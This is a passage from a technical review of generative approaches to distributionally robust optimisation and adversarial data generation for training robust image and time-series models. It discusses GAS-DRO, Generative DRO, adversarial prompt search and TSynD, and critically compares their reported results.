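The search needs only each sample's loss and the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the generator's parameters ψ. For example, a generator might have a single parameter p, the probability that it produces a hard example rather than an easy one. At p = 0.1, the gradient of the log-probability is 1/0.1 = 10 for a hard example and −1/0.9 ≈ −1.11 for an easy one. If their losses are 2.0 and 0.1, the average of loss times gradient is 0.1 × 2.0 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.11 ≈ 1.9, so the search raises p.

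For a diffusion model, the relevant probability is the probability of the whole denoising path, from pure noise to finished example. Each step adds Gaussian noise to the network's prediction, so the log-probability of a path is a constant minus the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted steps, each divided by twice the noise variance.

The diffusion experiments use a more stable variant called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It draws paths from the reference generator and multiplies each path's loss by the ratio of the path's probability under the new generator to its probability under the reference. The objective stops rewarding further increases in this ratio once it passes 1.4. The search therefore mainly raises the probability of hard paths that the reference generator already produces. New inputs can still appear, because a change in the network also affects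 similar paths.

Wen and Yang prove that the inner search approaches the worst distribution in the set as the number of rounds grows, and that quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound on the error. The proof assumes that step 2 finds the best possible ψ every time, which gradient steps on a neural network cannot guarantee.

A second result covers generators that cannot represent every possible test distribution. Suppose that, within the budget, the generator can come within a Wasserstein distance Γ of the worst distribution, and that the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. The generator's limits then add at most LΓ to the gap between the worst loss the search finds and the true worst-case loss. If L = 2 and Γ = 0.05, they add at most 0.1. In practice Γ is unknown because nobody has seen the future test distributions.

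### What the reconstruction limit rules out

Wen and Yang claim that the limit on J keeps the generated distributions consistent with the nominal one. Their argument starts from the definition of the KL divergence:

KL(P0 || P_ψ) = E_{P0}[log P0] − E_{P0}[log P_ψ]

The first term on the right does not depend on the generator. The second, with its minus sign, is the quantity that diffusion models and VAEs are built to reduce, and their training loss is an upper bound on it. This gives

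KL(P0 || P_ψ) ≤ J(ψ) + R + C

R measures how well the generator's input noise or codes match those obtained from real data, and C depends mainly on the entropy of P0 (how spread out the real data are). Neither depends on the parameters that the adversary changes.

This divergence takes P0 as its first argument, the reverse of the order in an ordinary KL ball. It becomes infinite if the generator cannot produce an input that is possible under P0, but not if it adds new inputs. The bound barely constrains what those new inputs look like.

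A mixture shows how little. Let M be a distribution that draws from P0 with probability 0.9 and from some other distribution Q with probability 0.1. The probability of any example under M is at least 0.9 times its probability under P0, so

KL(P0 || M) ≤ log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105

This holds for every Q, including one that produces random static or grids with negative emissions. A mixture with 1% of such samples has a divergence of at most 0.01, and one with 50% has at most 0.69. Removing real data can increase the divergence much more. If a group makes up 10% of P0 and the generator cuts its share to 0.1%, the divergence is about 0.37, even if the generator is otherwise perfect.

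Absurd samples often have a high loss, so the adversary also has a reason to add them. If the ordinary loss is 0.02 and the loss on absurd samples is 1, mixing in 10% of them raises the average to 0.118, almost six times the original. The reconstruction loss is hardly a stronger safeguard than the KL bound. In the continuous-time theory of diffusion models, if the loss uses the same weights as the bound, a model that had learned M perfectly would have a loss on real data at most 0.105 above the minimum.

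The bound therefore keeps real data covered, but it does not by itself exclude absurd samples. The budget also does not translate directly into a KL radius, because C is unknown and the scale of J depends on the data and the generator. Wen and Yang used a budget of 0.015 for electricity and 65 for handwritten digits.

Realism has to come from the generator and from how the search changes it. In the electricity experiment, the adversary started from a diffusion model trained on real sequences and fine-tuned only the last 15 of 500 denoising steps, with a small learning rate and the limit of 1.4 on the ratio. These choices probably keep most samples close to what the original generator would produce, but they are not part of the guarantee. Test error was lowest at a budget of about 0.015 and rose with larger budgets, which is consistent with the search adding data that was less relevant.

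### Where related methods place the limit

DRAGEN (Ren and Majumdar, 2022) uses a VAE but keeps its decoder fixed. It defines a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of the training examples' codes, moves the codes within that ball in directions that raise the loss, and decodes them into new examples. The decoder restricts what these examples can look like, but a code far from all the training codes may still decode into something strange.

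Like GAS-DRO, P-DRO (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) changes the generator's parameters, but it keeps the ordinary KL limit, KL(P_ψ || P0). It therefore cannot rely on new inputs, even though a generator could supply them. Wen and Yang also suspect that the crude approximations in P-DRO's training objective hurt its results.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) presents a forerunner of GAS-DRO that works only with diffusion models. It places the same kind of limit on the score-matching loss, another form of the denoising loss. The paper reports the same electricity results as the later work, so the two papers amount to one experiment.

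*3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026) keeps this limit but replaces the prediction error with the loss from the resulting decision. For instance, a cloud company has to reserve processors for language models before it knows the demand. Forecasts that are 10% too high and 10% too low have similar squared errors, but the high forecast wastes some money, while the low one can seriously degrade the service. The generator therefore searches for demand patterns that lead to harmful decisions, and the predictor trains to reduce the loss from them. In simulations of this task, the method did better than other forms of DRO and data augmentation under distribution shift.

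### Forecasting carbon intensity on other grids

The main test of GAS-DRO is the electricity task from the start of the report. It has 438 training sequences and 14 test sets of 312 sequences each. Two of the test sets come from earlier years in California, and four come from each of the other three grids. Every method trained the same small recurrent network.

The forecasting network was also fine-tuned without an adversary, on samples from a diffusion model that had learned to imitate the training data. This comparison is particularly useful for judging the adversarial search.

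| Training method | Mean squared error, average of 14 sets | Mean squared error, worst set | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 0.0450 | 0.0946 | 143 |
| Wasserstein DRO (relaxed) | 0.0342 | 0.0879 | 2,896 |
| KL reweighting | 0.0288 | 0.0831 | 149 |
| Generated data, no adversary | 0.0271 | 0.0834 | 130 |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 0.0820 | 1,799 |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 | 2,191 |
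| GAS-DRO with a diffusion model | 0.0163 | 0.0509 | 1,897 |
| GAS-DRO with a VAE | 0.0168 | 0.0463 | 494 |

GAS-DRO with a diffusion model cut the average error by nearly two thirds and beat all the rival methods on every test set. But training on generated data without an adversary lowered the error from 0.0450 to 0.0271, which is about 62% of that improvement. Wen and Yang credit the diffusion model and the adversarial search with a gain of 39.7% each. These percentages are equal only because the second is measured from the error left after the first gain.

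The search mattered more where the shift raised error most, as one would hope from a worst-case method. On the worst test set, Queensland in 2023, generated data alone supplied only about 26% of the improvement. GAS-DRO's error there was still more than ten times its error of 0.0047 on California in 2022.

Wen and Yang also added three kinds of noise to the test sequences. Training on generated data without an adversary gave about 66% of GAS-DRO's average improvement under Gaussian noise. The share was about 76% when they added smooth random waves or overwrote 30% of each sequence with a constant. Noise normally makes forecasting harder, but the smooth waves lowered GAS-DRO's error on the 2024 Queensland data from 0.0450 to 0.0355. These tests are therefore weaker evidence than the ones without added noise.

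The main comparison calls for some caution. It includes no measure of variation between runs, which matters with only 438 training sequences. Wen and Yang also chose the budget that gave the best average over their validation sets. If those sets came from the shifted years and regions, the choice used information that a real user would not have, although the rival methods had the same advantage.

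Halving the width of the diffusion model's network raised the average error from 0.0163 to 0.0178 and the error on the worst set from 0.0509 to 0.0608. Yet a simple VAE with only two numbers in each code almost matched the full diffusion model on average and beat it on the worst set. The results therefore don't depend on a powerful generator, at least for data this simple.

The VAE version also needed about a quarter of the diffusion version's training time and less than half its graphics memory (5.8 against 12.2 gigabytes). The diffusion version took 13 times as long as ordinary training, mostly because it repeatedly draws samples through many denoising steps. KL reweighting took hardly any extra time and achieved more than half of GAS-DRO's average improvement, so it is sensible to try first. The 130 seconds for generated data without an adversary presumably exclude the time spent training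 the diffusion model. After training, all the methods run equally fast because they use only the forecasting network.

### Handwritten digits

All 14 electricity test sets differ from the training data, so they don't measure how much accuracy GAS-DRO loses on in-distribution data. A second experiment gives some indication. Wen and Yang trained a classifier on 4,096 MNIST images and tested it on other MNIST images, on USPS (digits from US mail), and on versions of both sets with noise or missing patches.

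The generator was a VAE. To make training examples, the method encoded real digits, moved the codes slightly, and decoded them with the adversarial decoder.

| Accuracy (%) | MNIST | USPS | USPS with missing patches | Average of 8 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.6 | 60.2 | 42.4 | 62.0 |
| KL reweighting | 86.9 | 63.9 | 45.4 | 65.3 |
| Wasserstein DRO (relaxed) | 85.7 | 65.5 | 46.1 | 67.1 |
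| DRAGEN | 82.7 | 64.1 | 46.8 | 68.3 |
| GAS-DRO | 85.3 | 71.8 | 50.6 | 71.5 |

GAS-DRO gained almost 12 points on USPS and lost only 0.3 on MNIST. The USPS gain is surprising because the pixel and feature attacks of Volpi and colleagues helped little on that dataset. DRAGEN used the same type of VAE, so a better generator doesn't explain GAS-DRO's lead over it.

However, the classifier was extremely small, with a single hidden layer of eight units and images of 14 by 14 pixels. It scored 85.6% on MNIST, far below what ordinary networks reach. The larger networks in the earlier digit experiments, trained by ERM on 10,000 images, scored between 77% and 79% on USPS, better than GAS-DRO did here. The images were prepared differently, but the comparison suggests that some of GAS-DRO's gain came from compensating for a weak classifier.

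This experiment also cannot separate the effect of the adversary from that of the VAE, because its augmentation baseline added a little Gaussian noise to the images and used no generator. VAE samples drawn without the adversary might have produced part of the gain, as diffusion samples did on the electricity data.

### Generative DRO and the current context

*Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) applies the idea to choosing a single decision instead of training a model. For example, a shop has to order stock for tomorrow and has a generator that turns the last ten days of sales into possible demands. If the generator is wrong, the order will be wrong too. Generative DRO leaves the generator unchanged and looks for an order that does reasonably well even if the true demand differs somewhat from the generated one. The nominal distribution here is the generator's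 output.

Let x be the current context (here, recent sales), a the decision, y the outcome and f(a, y) the cost. G(· | x) is the frozen generator's distribution over outcomes, and Q_ψ(· | x) is that of a second, adversarial generator. The objective is

minimise over a the maximum over ψ of E[f(a, y)] with y drawn from Q_ψ(· | x), subject to S(Q_ψ(· | x), G(· | x)) ≤ r

S is the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed variant of the squared Wasserstein distance that can be estimated from samples alone. The frozen generator can therefore be a commercial system that only returns samples, or a generative adversarial network, which has no reconstruction loss to limit. The adversary, however, needs parameters that gradient steps can change. It is usually a copy of the frozen generator, so that its outcomes keep the structure the original learned.

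The smoothing comes from a penalty on the transport plan, which is the list of how much sand goes from each place to each other place. The penalty favours plans that spread every grain over many destinations, and it makes the best plan quicker to compute and the result differentiable. But it also makes the cost of moving a distribution onto itself greater than zero. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this:

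S(P, Q) = OT(P, Q) − ½OT(P, P) − ½OT(Q, Q)

where OT is the penalised transport cost. Suppose P has samples at 0 and 2, and Q has samples at 1 and 3. The cheapest plan without a penalty moves each sample by 1, at a squared cost of 1. With a very strong penalty, each sample goes half to one destination and half to the other. The four squared distances are 1, 9, 1 and 1, so the cost is 3. By the same calculation, moving P or Q onto itself costs 2. The divergence is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, the same as without the penalty. (The two do not always agree exactly.)

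Unlike the reconstruction limit, this one restricts how far unusual outcomes can be from the generator's own. With little smoothing, moving 10% of the outcomes by a distance D uses about 0.1D² of the allowed radius, so a radius of 2.5 would let that 10% move at most 5 units. This makes distant absurd outcomes impossible or extremely rare, but nearby ones remain possible, and the structure of the adversarial generator has to exclude them.

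Zhang and colleagues object to limits that average over all contexts, such as GAS-DRO's limit on reconstruction loss. Suppose 1% of the training contexts are days before a public holiday. A generator could raise its reconstruction loss by 1.0 on only those days, and the average would rise by just 0.01. The generator might then produce very unrealistic data for the day on which the shop has to decide. Generative DRO instead measures the divergence in the current context only.

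The drawback is that the search has to run again for every decision. Each round updates the adversarial generator several times, adjusts a multiplier much as GAS-DRO does, and then improves the decision. In the navigation experiment below, a high-risk task could take 500 rounds with 40 generator updates each, or 20,000 updates, which is a lot of computation for a robot that has to choose a path while people are walking around it.

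If f changes by at most L per unit of distance between outcomes, an adversary within radius r can change the expected cost of a decision by at most about L√r, apart from a small correction for the smoothing.

The guarantee for the whole algorithm is weaker. It bounds how far the final decision's worst-case cost can exceed the best possible, but the bound includes a term of about 2L√r that further computation does not reduce. Minimising the average cost on the frozen generator's samples, without an adversary, already gives a decision whose worst-case cost is within 2L√r of the best possible. The theorem therefore does not show that the adversarial search improves on this simpler approach, and the evidence for the method is experimental.

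### Inventory and navigation results

The first experiment used simulated demand for 20 products. Each unit of unmet demand cost 15 to 25, and each unsold unit cost 1 to 3. In about a tenth of contexts, which Zhang and colleagues call rare, demand had a 10% chance of following a shifted pattern. A VAE trained on this data tends to underrepresent that pattern because it appears in only about 1% of cases.

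The second experiment used M5, a set of real retail sales records. It covered 300 test days for the 20 products with the fewest days without sales. Each missing unit cost 20 and each unsold unit cost 2. In the table, regret is the average cost minus the average cost for an ideal decision-maker who knows the true demand distribution. That distribution is unknown for the real data, so the last column gives the average cost instead.

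| Method | Regret, frequent contexts | Regret, rare contexts | Average cost, real sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen generator only | 13.6 | 22.6 | 1,230 |
| KL reweighting of its samples | 28.4 | 26.6 | 1,459 |
| Free movement of its samples | 13.7 | 18.4 | 1,213 |
| GAS-DRO | 8.2 | 15.9 | 1,712 |
| Generative DRO | 6.6 | 9.0 | 1,203 |

Regret in rare contexts fell by 60%, from 22.6 to 9.0. The total cost in those contexts fell by only 2.5%, from 537 to 523, because most of it is unavoidable. About 20 of the 200 test contexts were rare.

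On real sales data, Generative DRO lowered the cost by about 2% compared with the frozen generator and by less than 1% compared with moving its samples freely. Without a margin of error, it is hard to tell whether the second difference is due to chance. GAS-DRO did badly because it ordered far too much stock. The comparison was uneven, though, because the other robust methods used a larger radius when recent costs had been high, while GAS-DRO used the same budget every day.

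The third experiment used SocialGAN, a pre-trained generative adversarial network that predicts how pedestrians will walk. It observes 8 frames of movement and generates possible paths for the next 12. A simulated robot had to choose 12 steps towards a goal before it knew where the people would go. Zhang and colleagues built 200 tasks from 50 recorded scenes, choosing routes where SocialGAN predicted a 60% to 90% chance that a robot going straight ahead would hit someone. They checked each plan against the pedestrians' real paths. A collision meant coming within 0.5 metres of a person, and a near miss within 0.8 metres.

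| Method | Collisions | Near misses | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen generator only | 22 | 106 | 200 |
| KL reweighting of its samples | 14 | 90 | 200 |
| Free movement of its samples | 34 | 72 | 142 |
| Generative DRO | 11 | 55 | 195 |

Generative DRO halved the number of collisions, preventing 11, but the robot failed to reach its goal in five tasks. KL reweighting, which adds no new paths, prevented 8 collisions, and the robot reached its goal in every task. The difference of three collisions could easily be chance, especially since each scene supplied four tasks. The drop in near misses, from 90 to 55, is better evidence that the new paths helped.

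Moving the predicted paths freely made the robot less safe and often kept it from reaching its goal. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to distorted paths that no longer resemble how people walk together. That is plausible, but this method also had a fixed 180 rounds of optimisation, while Generative DRO had up to 500 on high-risk tasks. The comparison also omits a robot that uses the frozen generator but keeps a wider margin. All the plans aimed to stay about 0.55 metres from the predicted pedestrians, and a wider margin might have avoided many of the same collisions.

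## Steering a generator towards a model's failures

GAS-DRO and Generative DRO search by changing a generator's weights. With a large text-to-image model, it is easier to change the prompt instead, which is the text that describes the picture. Such a model has learned from a vast collection of web images, so a prompt can add snow, fog or darkness that the classifier's training data lacks.

The simplest approach is to write the prompts in advance. In *Making Computer Vision Models Robust and Adaptive*, Yeo (2023) calls this open-loop generation, because the trained model has no effect on which images the generator makes. In closed-loop generation, the model's loss on the generated images guides the generator towards cases that the model handles badly.

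ALIA (Automated Language-guided Image Augmentation) uses one model to caption sample images from the new setting and GPT-4 to summarise the captions as a few scenes, such as a bird standing in a snowy forest. It then generates training images of those scenes. The method is open-loop, so it does not adjust its prompts if the generated images are unlike the new setting or if the classifier already gets them right.

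### Optimising the prompt

*Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (Yeo, Atanov and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of feedback. Its generator, Stable Diffusion, turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient steps can adjust these numbers directly, so the search can use embeddings that match no real word.

1. Train a model on the real data.
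2. Create a prompt from a few invented words (5 or 10 in the classification experiments).
3. Take a label from the training set, generate an image that should fit it, and compute the model's loss on that image.
4. Follow the gradient back through the generator to the embeddings, and change them to raise the loss. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a thousand times or more.
5. Generate a set of labelled images with the finished prompts, and fine-tune the model on them.

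The search can also pull the images towards a target setting using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. Let w be the embeddings, x̃ a generated image and y its label. The full objective is

maximise over w: E[ℓ(θ; x̃, y)] − λ₁‖T(w) − t‖² + λ₂E[cos(I(x̃), v)]

T and I are CLIP's text and image encoders, t is the average encoding of written descriptions of the target, such as "fog", and v is the average encoding of unlabelled target images. The last term uses the cosine, which is highest when two encodings point in the same direction. The resulting prompts are called adversarial prompts when λ₁ and λ₂ are both zero, and guided adversarial prompts when either is above zero.

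PGD finds a separate perturbation for each image, but here one prompt applies to many images. The search therefore finds a shared change of style or setting, which is closer to what happens when a camera moves to a new forest. The uncertainty set is whatever the frozen generator can produce from some prompt.

The gradient has to pass through every denoising step, so Yeo and colleagues use only five steps during the search. In the depth experiments below, finding one prompt took about half an hour on an A100 GPU.

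### When the search defeats the label

Each generated image needs a correct label, but searching for high loss favors images that no longer match their labels. The model's loss on such an image is high even when the model correctly identifies what the image shows.

For depth estimation, where the label is the distance to every point in the scene, the method uses ControlNet, an addition to a diffusion model that makes the image follow a supplied depth map. With a strong enough adversarial prompt, the image no longer matched the map. For animals, the method keeps the animal's pixels from a real photograph and generates only the surroundings. This did not protect the label either, because the search led the generator to add a second animal there, such as an elephant beside the giraffe.

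Suppose there are seven classes and the label is "giraffe". If the picture contains an elephant, the model might give "elephant" a probability of 0.94 and every other class 0.01. The loss is then −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6. If a confusing background instead leads the model to give every class a probability of 1/7, the loss is only log 7 ≈ 1.9. A search for the highest loss would therefore select the picture with the elephant.

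Yeo and colleagues address this for animals by maximising the entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities. The entropy is about 0.33 for the elephant picture and 1.95 for the confusing background, so the search now moves towards the background. The search may still add an animal that belongs to none of the seven classes.

They use two other remedies. First, they stop the search once the loss reaches a set limit. For one depth network the limit was 0.08, a little over three times its error on ordinary images. Second, they start the denoising from a real image with added noise instead of from pure noise, which keeps the result close to a scene whose label is known. The CLIP terms also discourage unrealistic pictures.

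All of these restrict the search without checking the label of any finished image. ALIA has a filter that uses a pre-trained classifier's confidence to discard bad images, but it would also discard images made to confuse that classifier. Yeo and colleagues therefore compared the methods without the filter. According to the ALIA paper, removing it lowers ALIA's score by about two points on one dataset. Some check would still be useful, since *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) reviews evidence that artefacts in generated images can harm generalisation when designers use the images indiscriminately.

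### Depth estimation under corruption

The depth experiments used two networks, a U-Net trained on indoor scenes and a larger transformer called DPT. The tests included common corruptions such as blur and noise, corruptions that account for the scene's geometry, and Replica, a separate collection of indoor scenes. None of the prompts in this table had CLIP guidance. The two networks' errors are on different scales.

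| Extra training data | U-Net, clean | U-Net, common corruptions | U-Net, 3D corruptions | U-Net, Replica | DPT, common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35 | 4.93 | 4.79 | 5.38 | 3.76 |
| Untargeted prompt ("room") | 2.47 | 5.03 | 4.17 | 5.30 | 4.06 |
| Adversarial prompts | 2.49 | 4.36 | 4.02 | 5.12 | 3.40 |
| Adversarial prompts, anchored to real images | 2.59 | 4.20 | 3.88 | 4.96 | 3.35 |
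| Deep augmentation | 2.42 | 4.24 | 3.70 | 5.01 | 2.83 |
| Style augmentation | 2.42 | 4.15 | 3.85 | 5.16 | 2.80 |

Training on images from anchored adversarial prompts cut the U-Net's error on common corruptions by 15% but raised its error on clean images by 10%. The search mattered here, since images from the untargeted prompt increased both errors. On the 3D corruptions, however, the untargeted images alone produced about two thirds of the improvement.

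The results in the last two rows weaken the case for the method. Deep augmentation distorts real images by disturbing the inside of an image-to-image network, and style augmentation repaints them in other styles. Neither needs a text-to-image model or a search for failures. Yeo and colleagues describe the two augmentations' results as comparable to those of adversarial prompts, but on DPT both did much better on common corruptions, and on the U-Net both reduced clean accuracy less. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) combines restyling with generated images, without steering them towards errors.

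Guided prompts helped when the generator could produce the target. For blur, as few as ten generated images lowered the error substantially. The word "fog" alone produced a light haze, while adding the adversarial term produced thick fog. The generator could not produce some other corruptions, such as noise, because the description was too vague or the sample images shared too many other features.

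### Camera traps and birds

The iWildCam experiment used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The training set had about 6,000 images, with as few as 50 for some classes, and the test images came from two camera locations that did not appear in training. The generated set had 2,224 images. Yeo and colleagues tested a convolutional network (ResNet) and a transformer (ViT), and also trained each model on the data generated for the other.

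| Generated data | ResNet accuracy (%) | ViT accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted prompts | 72.94 | 73.07 |
| Guided adversarial prompts made for the ResNet | 83.97 | 72.61 |
| Guided adversarial prompts made for the ViT | 83.87 | 77.21 |

The ResNet gained 11 points and the ViT about 4. Yeo and colleagues conclude that each network learns most from data made for it. That holds for the ViT, which did slightly worse with the ResNet's data than with untargeted data, but the ResNet did equally well with data made for either network. In the depth experiments, the U-Net and DPT also shared many failures. The U-Net's error was 7.63 on images made to defeat it, 7.17 on images made to defeat DPT, and 2.55 on the original images.

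Unlike the untargeted prompts, the guided prompts were found using images from the test set. Yeo and colleagues divided it into four groups, by location and by day or night, and used 64 unlabelled images from each to guide the search. The 11-point gain from the guided prompts therefore shows how well the method adapts to a known distribution shift, which is an easier problem than preparing for an unknown one.

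Two other comparisons are fairer. ALIA also uses sample images of the target, and guided adversarial prompts beat it at every dataset size. With fewer generated images, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points for the adversarial methods and by 9 for ALIA. Adversarial prompts without guidance used no test images, and they often produced snowy scenes that did not match the test locations. When generated images were scarce, they still beat ALIA and came close to the guided version.

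Unguided prompts did not work on Waterbirds. Yeo and colleagues used a harder version of the dataset, with 1,139 training images in which every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. The two rare groups are empty, so group DRO would have nothing to reweight. Unguided adversarial prompts did about as well as the prompt "nature" when few images were generated, and worse when more were. They produced images that the classifier got wrong but that looked nothing like the land and water scenes in the test set.

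Guided adversarial prompts did best on Waterbirds when generated images were scarce. They mostly produced the missing combinations, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. This is partly because the method finds separate prompts for each kind of bird, whereas ALIA uses the same scenes for both. Accuracy was 84.0% with guidance from text descriptions of the target and 77.3% with guidance from sample images, although sample images usually worked better for depth.

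### One round or many

The results above come from a single round of search. Yeo and colleagues also tried eight rounds of search, generation and fine-tuning on the depth task, keeping the total number of prompts and images the same. The first round brought the largest improvement, and the final error was about the same as with a single round. New adversarial prompts became harder to find in later rounds unless each prompt had more invented words.

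*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop without any real training images. A classifier trains on generated images until its accuracy on a small set of real validation images stops improving. The method then generates new images about which the current classifier is uncertain, adds them to the training set, and resumes training.

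This method steers each image during generation instead of searching for a prompt. At each denoising step, it estimates what the finished image will look like, computes the classifier's entropy on that estimate, and nudges the image to raise that entropy. This approximates generating a huge pool of images and keeping only the uncertain ones, with up to a fifth of the computation. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the method beat earlier work while using an eighth as many generated images and 30% fewer training steps. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also report gains of up to 15% over training on real photographs when the test images were sketches or other artistic renderings.

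Each new batch raised accuracy in their experiments, but it also enlarged the training set, whereas Yeo and colleagues held the size fixed. Despite the apparent conflict, this finding is compatible with the eight-round result if later rounds help mainly by adding useful images.

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues support their method with a theory of linear classifiers, in which training on examples near the decision boundary gives higher accuracy from fewer examples. The theory assumes that every example has the correct label, even close to the boundary. But a generator can mislabel images, and is probably most likely to do so near the boundary between two classes.

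Other recent methods use different signals. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes TADA, which generates variations of the examples that a network is slow to learn. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) steers a diffusion model towards patterns that stay stable across settings rather than towards the classifier's errors.

### Generating images that divide the model

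In medicine, a wrong label can be hard to spot by eye, so methods that preserve the label are especially valuable. In *TSynD*, Niemeijer, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2024) alter the codes of real medical images to raise the classifier's epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned. They argue that raising the loss pushes an image towards another class, which raising epistemic uncertainty does not do, so a search that raises the loss needs extra limits to preserve the label.

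To estimate this uncertainty, TSynD runs the classifier several times with different parts switched off at random. It then computes the mutual information:

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Suppose one run gives two diagnoses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average prediction is 0.5 for each diagnosis, which has an entropy of 0.69. Each run's own prediction has an entropy of 0.33, so the mutual information is about 0.37. If both runs give 0.5 and 0.5, the mutual information is zero. The search therefore favors images on which predictions differ between versions of the model, and avoids images for which every version's prediction is uncertain in the same way.

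This makes label errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. A scan altered until it lies between two diagnoses could also make the model's predictions disagree, and TSynD assumes that the original label still applies.

Niemeijer and colleagues tested the method on six medical image datasets, training the classifier on 1% or 10% of the images. Each training batch was half real images and half altered ones, which the method recomputed after every update. The next table averages their 12 results.

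| Training method | Ordinary test images (%) | Gaussian noise added (%) | Adversarial attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 69.0 | 46.6 | 32.4 |
| Random changes to the codes | 70.6 | 46.9 | 36.8 |
| TSynD | 71.4 | 53.9 | 49.4 |

On ordinary test images, random changes produced about two thirds of the average gain and beat TSynD in 3 of the 12 cases. The search made much more difference on noisy or attacked images. But the autoencoder had trained on all the images, at least ten times as many as the classifier saw, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra data. The attack appears to be the one-step FGSM, and testing with it can overstate robustness. None of the tests involved a different hospital or scanner.

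A later method by the same group, *Uncertainty-Aware ControlNet* (Niemeijer, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2025), does involve a different scanner. The task is to outline the layers of the retina in scans from a cheap home device, using labels only from a high-quality clinical device. Niemeijer and colleagues criticise TSynD for being slow, changing images only slightly and not guaranteeing that anatomical structures keep their shape.

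The new method trains two controls for a diffusion model. One is trained on the labelled clinical scans and makes an image follow a given outline of the retina. The other is trained on clinical and home scans, without labels, and sets how uncertain the segmentation model should be about the image, on a scale from 0 to 100. Combining an outline from a clinical scan with a level of uncertainty typical of home scans produces a labelled image that looks like a home scan. Niemeijer and colleagues report better segmentation than with methods that transfer the style of one scanner to the other.

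The model's uncertainty is higher on home scans than on clinical ones, so raising the uncertainty level mostly makes the generated images look more like home scans. The method needs unlabelled images from the new device to learn this relationship, and a single uncertainty value may not distinguish between shifts that raise the model's uncertainty equally.

### Training a model to be unsure

*Improving Uncertainty Calibration via Prior Augmented Data* (Willette, Lee and Hwang, 2021) avoids the label problem by giving the generated inputs no class label. Its generator searches for inputs on which the model is confident without good reason, and the model then learns to be less confident there. The aim is a model that recognises unfamiliar inputs, even if it cannot classify them correctly.

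The generator minimises the sum of three terms:

entropy of the model's prediction − entropy of the generated inputs + mean squared distance to nearby real data

The first term favors inputs on which the model is confident, the second keeps the inputs varied, and the third keeps them close enough to the real data to be useful. Training penalizes the model when its prediction on a generated input differs from the prior, which for classification gives every class the same probability. The penalty is weighted by 1 − exp(−d²/2s²), where d is the distance to the nearest real example and s is a chosen scale. The weight is 0 at a real example, 0.39 at a distance of s, and 0.86 at 2s, so the model can stay confident where it has data.

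The penalty lowered classification accuracy when applied directly, so Willette and colleagues gave the network an extra output that softens its probabilities without changing their order. They tested this method on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with four kinds of network that estimate their own uncertainty.

| Network | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
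|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 45 | 45 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Deep ensemble | 52 | 48 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Rank-one Bayesian network | 43 | 45 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| SWAG | 59 | 59 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The method greatly improved the two worst-calibrated networks but made one of the other two slightly worse and the other clearly worse. On corrupted MNIST digits, calibration improved for all four, though the deep ensemble's accuracy fell from 68% to 60%. The method also improved calibration under a real shift, in which models trained on New York house prices from 2008 and 2009 predicted prices up to 2019.

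When Willette and colleagues removed the first, adversarial term from the generator's objective, results on most of their eight regression datasets barely changed, and they describe the term as optional. Varied inputs near the real data seem to be enough to get most of the benefit.

### Using the generator at test time

All of these methods try to anticipate the new setting during training. In *Test-Time Modification*, Jadon, Niemeijer and Asano (2025) instead leave the trained model unchanged and edit each test image with an image editor. If a model has learned from street scenes in clear daylight, the editor turns a night scene into a sunny one before the model processes it. The designer only has to describe the training setting, which is already known.

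A language model writes an instruction for the editor to remove bad weather and darkness while keeping every object in place. For segmentation, the method averages the predictions on the original and edited images in case the editor has changed something important. The table gives the overlap score used for SYNTHIA above, averaged over five networks trained on clear-weather scenes.

| Test images | No editing | Flux.1 Kontext Max | Qwen-Image-Edit |
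|---|---|---|---|
| Bad weather and night (ACDC) | 50.4 | 58.8 | 61.4 |
| Night (Dark Zurich) | 28.6 | 45.0 | 46.3 |
| Night, different country (BDD100K-Night) | 29.7 | 43.1 | 44.3 |
| Mixed conditions, different country (BDD100K) | 51.8 | 54.2 | 51.7 |

Image editing helped most on night scenes and hardly at all when the main change was the country. On that last set, the strongest network's score fell from 58.0 to 55.0 with Qwen-Image-Edit.

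A ResNet-50 with ordinary training was 36.1% accurate on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renderings of everyday objects. The best combination of training-time augmentations raised accuracy to 46.8%, adversarial training on small pixel changes lowered it to 31.4%, and editing the test images raised it to 60.8%. The comparison favours editing because the editor was trained on far more images than the classifier. The editor must already represent what a dog looks like to turn a cartoon dog into a realistic one, so it does part of the recognition itself.

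The editor can also make an image's label wrong, as an adversarial prompt can. For example, one poorly worded instruction removed a car along with the snow. In a test of object detection at night, Qwen-Image-Edit raised one detector's overall score from 13.4 to 18.4 but lowered its score for people from 16.1 to 5.0, which would make the detector worse for a self-driving car.

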